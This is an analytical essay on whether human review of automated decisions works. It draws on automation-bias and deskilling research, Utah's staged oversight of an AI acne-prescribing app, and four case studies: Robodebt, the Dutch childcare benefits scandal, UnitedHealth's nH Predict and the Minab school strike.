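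In general, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if *ce* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of notices that are false, *c* the share of false notices that reviewers catch and *w* the share of correct notices that they cancel. This means that *e* must exceed *w*/(*c* + *w*). With *c* at 40 per cent and *w* at 2 per cent, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent, so the original program, with 5 per cent of its notices false, only just benefits. But this counts both kinds of mistake equally. If the agency thinks a false notice is ten times as bad as an uncollected debt, review is worthwhile as long as more than about one notice in 200 is false. An agency can't know whether its reviewers are helping until it chooses that weight.

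### Automation bias

Some false notices get through because they look exactly like correct ones, as the woman's merged record did. Reviewers also miss mistakes they could have spotted, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows a wrong output, and an error of omission when someone fails to act because no alert appeared. The agency's reviewers see only flagged files, so they risk errors of commission. Nobody looks at the other 980,000 records, although some may belong to people the agency has underpaid.

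Some trust in the program is reasonable, since a reviewer who has just read 95 correct files has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and finds that it is hard to give such judges effective help.

Checking also takes effort, which people tend to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if the correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. This supports the warning by Sterz and colleagues that reviewers will approve doubtful files if rejecting one takes more work. Even a diligent reviewer at the agency could do this when he has 99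 other files to get through.

It is unclear whether giving reviewers more time would help, because the evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with pathologists, suggests that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task and on how hard the machine's output is to verify. It also explains a common way of measuring automation bias, which is to count "negative consultations", cases where someone first reaches the right answer and then abandons it for the machine's wrong one. The agency can't measure how far flags sway its reviewers in this way, because they see the flag before the file and so there is no record of their answer without it. The improvement in the table from 40 to 60 per cent is also uncertain. Five more minutes with the merged record would not have helped the woman, because the record looked normal, though five minutes on the telephone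 probably would have.

Some people follow a machine's wrong advice more readily than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public who received advice from an AI system. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the public in 9.0 per cent. The cadets were not similarly more willing to accept correct advice. Training like the cadets' might therefore help the agency's reviewers to stop more false notices, but not to cancel fewer correct ones. The experiment tested only errors of commission.

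Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks they knew little about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on their normal work. The survey concludes that participants in the studies that found bias may have had no reason to review the machine's recommendations properly. This is encouraging for experts such as pathologists. The agency's reviewers, who know the work but have a daily quota, fall between the two groups.

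### Does a person improve on the machine?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of how well people alone, AI systems alone and the two together perform. It combined 106 experiments that each measured all three and were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most current AI systems existed. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output, as the agency's reviewers do.

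Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They used standard deviations so they could compare experiments that had different scales. For tasks where someone chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does, the shortfall was 0.27.

The averages combine two very different results. Where people were better than the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 and the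 combination 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

If that is right, reviewers are most useful where they know something the program doesn't, and there will be fewer such places as AI improves. The average is a slightly harsh standard, though, because it compares each combination with whichever side turned out to be better, and an agency can't know which that will be until it has run a trial. The experiments also measured only performance, and an agency may want a reviewer for other reasons, such as having somebody who can explain the decision.

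Neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating how confident it was made a significant difference on average, though designers often propose both as ways to improve oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest instead dividing the work so that people and the AI each do the parts they do better. Only three of the experiments had tried this, too few to draw a conclusion. The agency's decision to send reviewers only the doubtful files is a simple version of this approach.

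### Losing the skill to check

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that gets worse as machines improve. Designers of industrial plants automated processes because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left those operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over also requires skill, which people keep only by practising, and the machine now does the work that gave them practice. When something does go wrong, the situation is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than the old routine did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

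*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who supervise an AI system may gradually become less able to check it. It recommends that hospitals maintain their pathologists' expertise even when the AI could handle all the cases.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that may become cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. The study compared only procedures done without the software, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, the kind of growth they were looking for, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures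 before and 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after, a fall of about a fifth.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so different patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill, and treats the result as an early signal.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

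| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues think both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software in their other procedures while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The harm may therefore fade once doctors stop using the software. The trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, so the trial can't rule out a modest lasting loss.

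Learning with such software may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with it later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, though they studied only six doctors.

The Polish pattern is the one that should worry the agency, because its reviewers will never stop using the program. These studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not whether they catch the software's mistakes. It is only an inference that a doctor who has become worse at finding growths will also be worse at noticing what the software missed. The inference seems fair for the agency's reviewers too. They once decided cases from scratch, but someone hired five years from now may never have worked out a claimant's entitlement without a flag already on the file. The agency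 could maintain the skill by giving every reviewer a few unflagged files each week to work out in full.

### What critics say oversight is for

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies. Green argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can do the job, and evidence suggests that they can't. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. If a law requires a person to check each output, a government can justify adopting a bad program by pointing to that person. Agencies and vendors can then escape accountability, and the public gets a false sense of security.

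The debt notices show how this could happen without anybody lying. A minister can truthfully say that a trained official checks every notice before it goes out, even though 600 people will still get a false one. That statement would probably quiet more criticism than admitting that the program decides alone, although the two arrangements produce nearly the same number of mistakes. Green's complaint goes beyond statutes. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

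Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm. This resembles Gogoshin's proposal that everyone with a stake in a system should endorse it in advance, but Green puts the burden of proof on the agency. The manager would have to show how many mistakes the reviewers caught in a trial.

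A badly designed review may also harm the people who work closest to the machine. Madeleine Elish calls this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technological system by making a person absorb the blame. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so the failure could be attributed only to the pilots.

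*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) predicts the same in hospitals. If a chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient must not take, people will blame the nurse whose job is now to catch such mistakes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a casualty's treatment priority with no means of checking it. The agency's reviewer is in much the same position with the woman's merged record. In the experiments, people gave a human more of the blame when the teammate was an AI, and Elish's idea explains who gains from that habit. A company whose reviewers take the blame has less reason to repair its software.

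The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price trace many of these failures to confusion about the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers tend to add a person to an automated system, hoping to combine the strengths of both, without deciding what that person should do. The person might be there to correct mistakes, keep things running in an emergency, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, or just slow the process down. These jobs need different people and different working conditions. A reviewer who is supposed to correct mistakes needs time and information. If his job is to treat claimants with dignity, he needs to talk to them, which he can't do at 100 files a day. If the agency only wants somebody to be liable, it needs only his signature. An agency that never chooses among these jobs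 may well end up with a reviewer who just signs, because that costs the least.

### What a reviewer needs

Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and say it describes bad review. In their view, review works if reviewers have enough time, information the machine did not supply, the authority to change the result, and no penalty for disagreeing. These conditions overlap with those Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and the experiments support some better than others.

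The case for giving reviewers independent information is the strongest. People improved on the AI when they could see for themselves that it had misidentified the bird. The few judges who beat the bail algorithm did so by using facts it lacked. In the debt office, a reviewer who can only reread the merged record has no independent evidence to check the program against, but one who can call the woman and ask for her previous address can settle the matter in a few minutes. The experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that a little extra work is enough to deter people from disagreeing, even without a formal penalty, so the agency should make it as easy to question a flag as to approve it.

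These conditions take a lot of time to meet. Giving all 20,000 files 48 minutes each would take ten reviewers 200 working days, or most of a year, and the agency bought the program to avoid that kind of work. It can therefore give proper review to only some of the files, and it has to choose them well. The manager's choice depended on a trial that showed where the mistakes were. No reviewer could have caught the 200 false notices outside the doubtful group, because reviewers were not given those files.

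The agency can at least find out whether its review works. It could mix 100 files that it knows to be false into the ordinary work and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject about 40, they probably catch between 30 and 50 per cent of false files. Without such a test, the agency sees that its reviewers cancelled 780 notices, which looks like diligence, but not that 380 of those notices were correct or that 600 false ones went out. Green wants agencies to produce the kind of evidence this test provides, so he and the defenders of review disagree less about what good review requires than about how often anyone will pay for it.

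### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a scheme that reduces human review as the software proves reliable. In October 2026, the state allowed an app from the startup Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit, for $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment. It can prescribe only eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026).

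The scheme has three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors must independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. From then until the 500th patient, the app prescribes on its own and doctors review every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors review a sample of at least 10 per cent of cases each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the app passes to a human. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) adds that the first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95 per cent agreement between the app and the doctors, and no serious adverse events.

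Utah has also planned for the limits of human review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists "hard stops", such as pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18, for which the app must either refuse to prescribe or refer the patient to a doctor. Any severe adverse event pauses the app's independent prescribing and brings back full review. Agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to humans, which sensibly removes one reason not to be cautious.

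The first stage should reveal any common and visible fault. A program that picked the wrong cream for one patient in ten would have only about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent agreement over 100 cases, if the doctors noticed every mistake. But the test is much weaker against a program like the agency's. A program that is wrong one time in twenty would pass about 62 per cent of the time even with perfect reviewers, and about 80 per cent of the time with reviewers who catch 40 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly dispute 2 per cent of the correct answers. Reviewers who catch fewer mistakes agree with the machine more often, so the scheme would reduce their role sooner.

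Agreement with the app would be better evidence if the doctors wrote down their own prescriptions before seeing the app's. Two doctors who work independently may still both be influenced by the same recommendation. Separate prescriptions would also show how often the doctors disagree with each other, without which a 5 per cent disagreement with the app is hard to interpret. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that in Nolla's own tests the app agreed with doctors in more than 96 per cent of cases.

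Rare harms are likely to escape the first two stages. If the app does something dangerous to one patient in 1,000, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the first 500 patients will be affected. The monthly sample is better at catching rare harms because it continues for as long as the pilot does. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and 20 of them are wrong. There is an 88 per cent chance that the sample will include at least one of these, so somebody would probably notice within a month or two. If only two a month are wrong, the chance is 19 per cent in any one month but about 92 per cent over a year. Sampling can therefore show that the app is making mistakes, or has begun to make more of them, provided that the doctors recognise them. It does much less for individual patients, since nine out of ten wrong prescriptions will never be in the sample. Some of those patients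 will get a review because they complain of a side effect.

Reviewers can't see some mistakes at any stage. A doctor who reads the same questionnaire and looks at the same photographs as the app can't tell that a patient has misreported an allergy. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out people who should have received one but didn't. For acne, these gaps are probably acceptable. Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient can stop using a cream. The state says it is more reluctant to test uses of AI where a mistake could do serious or lasting damage. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, objects more broadly. He says an AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as people, and he doubts that it can.

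A false debt is easier to cancel than many medical mistakes are to cure, but it can be harder to notice. A patient whose face is peeling will know something is wrong, while someone billed for a false debt might assume that the agency's records are better than her own and pay.

During the last stage, most prescriptions will go out under the licence of a doctor who has not seen them. This could make the doctor a moral crumple zone, named on the prescription but with no influence over it. Utah has tried to prevent that by making the company responsible too. Nolla must either insure itself or buy insurance that covers its AI's mistakes, and it may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability broadly. A doctor chosen by the state's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. When the monthly sample looks bad, it is fairer to blame the doctor named on a prescription if they can stop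 the app, like the manager who signed for 200 false notices, than if they can only report the problem, more like the reviewer with 4.8 minutes.

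## Who answered for the harm in four documented cases

Utah decided in advance who would answer for its prescribing app. People usually work this out only after something has gone wrong, as in the four cases here: benefits scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, an American insurer's forecasts of how much nursing care patients need, and a US missile strike on a school in Iran. The questions in each case are what the data system did, where people were involved, who noticed the error, and who took the blame, apologised and paid. The evidence is much better for some cases than others. A royal commission with the power to summon witnesses spent almost a year on the Australian scheme, while the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the strike by late September 2026.

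### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. A program compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. The agency calculated benefits fortnight by fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year, so the scheme used income averaging, which spread the year's earnings evenly over 26 fortnights.

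Suppose a woman earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 16. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the program divides by 26, treating her as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight, the program calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$350 a fortnight for 16 fortnights, or A$5,600, although she owes nothing.

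The tax record and the division are both accurate, but the calculation wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, an Australian social policy professor, pointed out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such even earnings, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year. People also tend to claim benefits when they are earning least, so averaging usually moves income into the fortnights in which they claimed. The errors therefore mostly disadvantaged claimants.

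Officials had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). By the end of 2016, the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, roughly fifty times the earlier rate, according to the legal magazine LSJ. The department could work this fast because officials no longer had to obtain payslips from employers. Recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with documents from years earlier.

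Many people noticed the error. Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017 and had thought "they can't possibly have done that". The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the program kept making the same calculation for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these first-level decisions, so other claimants couldn't easily cite them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing the significant ones and bringing them to the attention of senior officials. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

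The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her dismay at the "dishonesty and collusion" that kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden. She referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which investigated only after a former High Court judge reconsidered the referrals, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

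In March 2026, the NACC (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials during the preparation of a Cabinet submission in 2015. In 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Both findings concern the deception of other officials, not what the notices did to the people who received them. Wilson's case also shows that an outside investigator who depends on an agency for information can't do much if its officials lie.

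The NACC cleared the other four. According to Information Age, they include Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department that ran the scheme, and Scott Morrison, who started it as social services minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison misled Cabinet, but the NACC blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to recognise misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed this as clearing him. If the NACC is right, he did not know what was wrong with the scheme, but blame also depends on what he could have found out.

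Morrison apologised as prime minister in June 2020. He told parliament that he would apologise for "any hurt or harm" in the way the government had dealt with the issue, without confirming that there had been any or naming any wrong. In March 2026, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek were much blunter in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The three ministers acknowledged the scheme's "serious effects" and between them called it illegal, immoral and a betrayal, but did not apologise in that statement. Their party, Labor, was in opposition when the scheme ran, so they were condemning other people's decisions.

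Taxpayers paid for the harm done by Australia's Robodebt scheme. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in debts cancelled or refunded, A$112 million in earlier damages and A$475 million in further compensation. The government had hoped to recover A$1.7 billion. A judge approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, and according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment of their losses will start to receive payments in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning. In Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026), she used the words of the headline to describe the decision not to refer anyone for criminal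 charges.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It used a program to score each application's risk of containing a mistake. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls this a risk classification model. The program adjusted itself over time and flagged people without Dutch nationality as possible fraudsters more often than Dutch citizens.

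Officials had to review each flagged application by hand. But according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), they had no information about why the program had given it a high score. They knew only that the family was under suspicion, so they had a reason to look for faults but couldn't judge whether the suspicion was sensible. If parents asked why the authority suspected them, the officials couldn't tell them.

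Much of the harm came from decisions by officials and judges rather than from the program. The tax authority read the law as requiring parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs to repay a whole year's benefit. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld that reading until October 2019. Staff also searched by hand for every applicant of a particular nationality after suspecting some people with links to it of fraud, according to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. A family could suffer the same harm whether a program or an official had selected its file.

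De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes how this affected one mother. Over eight benefit years, the authority reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000, some of it rightly. It also deducted her debts from her housing and healthcare benefits, so each demand made the next harder to meet. In 2017, creditors' deductions left her €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. She said she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the State didn't dispute this.

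In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the public learned of it only in 2020, after journalists and two members of parliament had pursued the affair for years. Mark Rutte's government apologised, and in January 2021 it accepted political responsibility by resigning. The resignation did little harm to Rutte's career. He stayed on as caretaker, won the next election and remained prime minister until 2024.

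Palmen became the minister in charge of redress. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Each gets back what the authority wrongly took, and at least €30,000. Parents who lost a house or a job can claim more, but Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that only 3,300 of about 19,000 such claimants had received the extra money by March 2026. One committee's queue would have taken 15 years to clear. In September, Palmen warned that a foundation handling many of the claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to make every offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

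The redress programme has also made large mistakes. The ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to a finding by the newspaper NRC reported in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC relied on seven people close to the assessments. At €30,000 or more each, the payments come to at least €600 million, which the ministry won't reclaim. Officials had warned about this internally, but senior civil servants and politicians ignored them, which delayed help for the real victims. This repeated the earlier failure to act on warnings, though this time mostly in the claimants' favour.

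The mother with the €200,000 in demands had received €197,092, and her three children had each received between €6,000 and €8,000 from a scheme for victims' children. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held that the State must compensate the children for their own losses, because the State could have foreseen that the demands would hit the whole family and had taken too little account of the children's interests. The court treated the family as exceptional, so other children can't simply rely on the ruling. Eight days later, three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, put questions to the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

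### nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, runs Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the government pays to cover older people. Patients leaving hospital often need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth had a program, nH Predict, that forecast how many days of care each patient would need by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

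Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued the company. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, has followed the case since, including in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

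The parties disagree about whether nH Predict made decisions. UnitedHealth says that it did not, that staff used it as a guide when telling families and care providers what support a patient might need, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The plaintiffs say that the forecasts overrode patients' own doctors. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* cites reporting by the news site STAT that managers pressed employees to use the technology to cut costs.

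If the target was as described, the decisions were automated for most practical purposes, whatever the company called them, because staff had little room to depart from the forecast. One per cent of a 20-day forecast is about five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an employee's average across patients, she could seldom follow a doctor's advice to extend one patient's stay without shortening another's. She could also easily become a moral crumple zone, since her name would be on a decision that she had little freedom to change.

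The best-known claim about nH Predict, that it has a 90 per cent error rate, is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a small number of appeals. The plaintiffs say that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably below 90 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

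Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole give a firmer minimum. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those. That is over 300,000 reversals, or nearly one refusal in ten, even if every unchallenged refusal was correct. The problem therefore extends well beyond one program, though naviHealth's record was worse than average. Federal investigators found that, among the refusals of nursing-home stays that naviHealth had processed, insurers reversed 97 per cent of those appealed.

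No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the families pursue their claim that UnitedHealth broke its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs may not have to show that the forecasts were inaccurate, because an insurer that promised a human decision and used a program instead could be in breach even if the program was right. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it meant the program to replace doctors, and who sat on its AI review board. Over the summer, the case moved towards a decision on whether it can cover everyone affected. Humana, which used the same program, faces a similar suit.

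So far the families have paid, spending about $220,000 on care in the named cases. The company seems unlikely to apologize while it denies wrongdoing and the families' lawyers could quote an apology. Doctors and relatives noticed the supposed errors at once, but each saw only one patient, and the employee they argued with had little to gain by agreeing if the alleged target was real.

### The school in Minab

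On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

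A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in a September 2026 report that the United States had not taken every possible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day in the town of Lamerd were war crimes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report isn't binding, though prosecutors might one day use it.

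The evidence for how the mistake happened is weaker. It comes mostly from officials who took part in the Pentagon's own inquiry and spoke to reporters anonymously. They said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Until the Pentagon publishes the findings, outsiders cannot check whether the officials left anything out, or whether any of them had reasons to emphasise some failures over others.

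According to these officials, the main military database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database used for targeting. The old entry went into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

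The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. The officials said the pace left less time for checking, and that Maven cut some of the staff's preparation from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, leaving one person out of ten at Central Command, which ran the attack. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. The officials didn't know whether a review would have caught the error.

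The head of Central Command said humans had the final say on targets, and The New Indian Express notes that no reporting so far shows an AI system choosing the school by itself. The target passed through several stages of human review, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Several reviewers who all trust the same wrong entry may catch few more errors than one reviewer would, just as five lenders that share one system all refuse the same people.

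The published accounts of the images are hard to reconcile. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that didn't show the school. Commercial images from 2017 and 2018 suggest that images from 2019 should have shown it. Either the military's images were older than reported or someone overlooked a playground in them, which would be a different kind of failure.

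The officials also said that some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. If they did, they made what researchers on automation bias call an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

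After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to rule it out. A person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible and that nobody had made sure Maven had one before the military came to depend on it, though it doesn't show that Palantir was to blame for the earlier version.

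Nobody has publicly taken the blame. In March, Hegseth promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it" (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still demanding the findings on 13 July. The next day, President Trump said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. By late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or apologised. If the officials are right about the staffing cuts, Hegseth heads the department that will decide how much to publish about his own decisions. Accountability requires someone outside the department who can demand answers, and so far neither Congress nor the United Nations has been able to make the Pentagon give them.

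### Warnings that reached nobody with the power to act

The table compares the four cases. Its entries for nH Predict rely partly on the plaintiffs' claims, and its entries for Minab rely partly on what the anonymous officials said.

| | Human check beforehand | Who noticed | Who took the blame | Who apologised | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Little or none | Tribunal members, staff, a professor | Two officials, for misleading other officials | Morrison, in general terms | Taxpayers |
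| Dutch benefits | Officials who didn't know the reason for a flag | One of the authority's own lawyers | The cabinet, collectively | The cabinet | Taxpayers |
| nH Predict | Staff with a target to match the forecast | Doctors and families | Nobody yet | Nobody known | The patients' families |
| Minab | Several stages that relied on one record | An analyst, in 2019 | The United States, according to the UN mission | Nobody | Nobody known |

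Human oversight was absent from most Robodebt notices and nominal in the Dutch reviews. It was probably nominal at naviHealth too, if the target was real. In Australia, outside tribunal members repeatedly reached the right answer, but the department effectively overruled them by carrying on. In the Minab case, by contrast, the reviewers had real authority to remove the school from the list, but they lacked information, and the team most likely to look for it wasn't involved.

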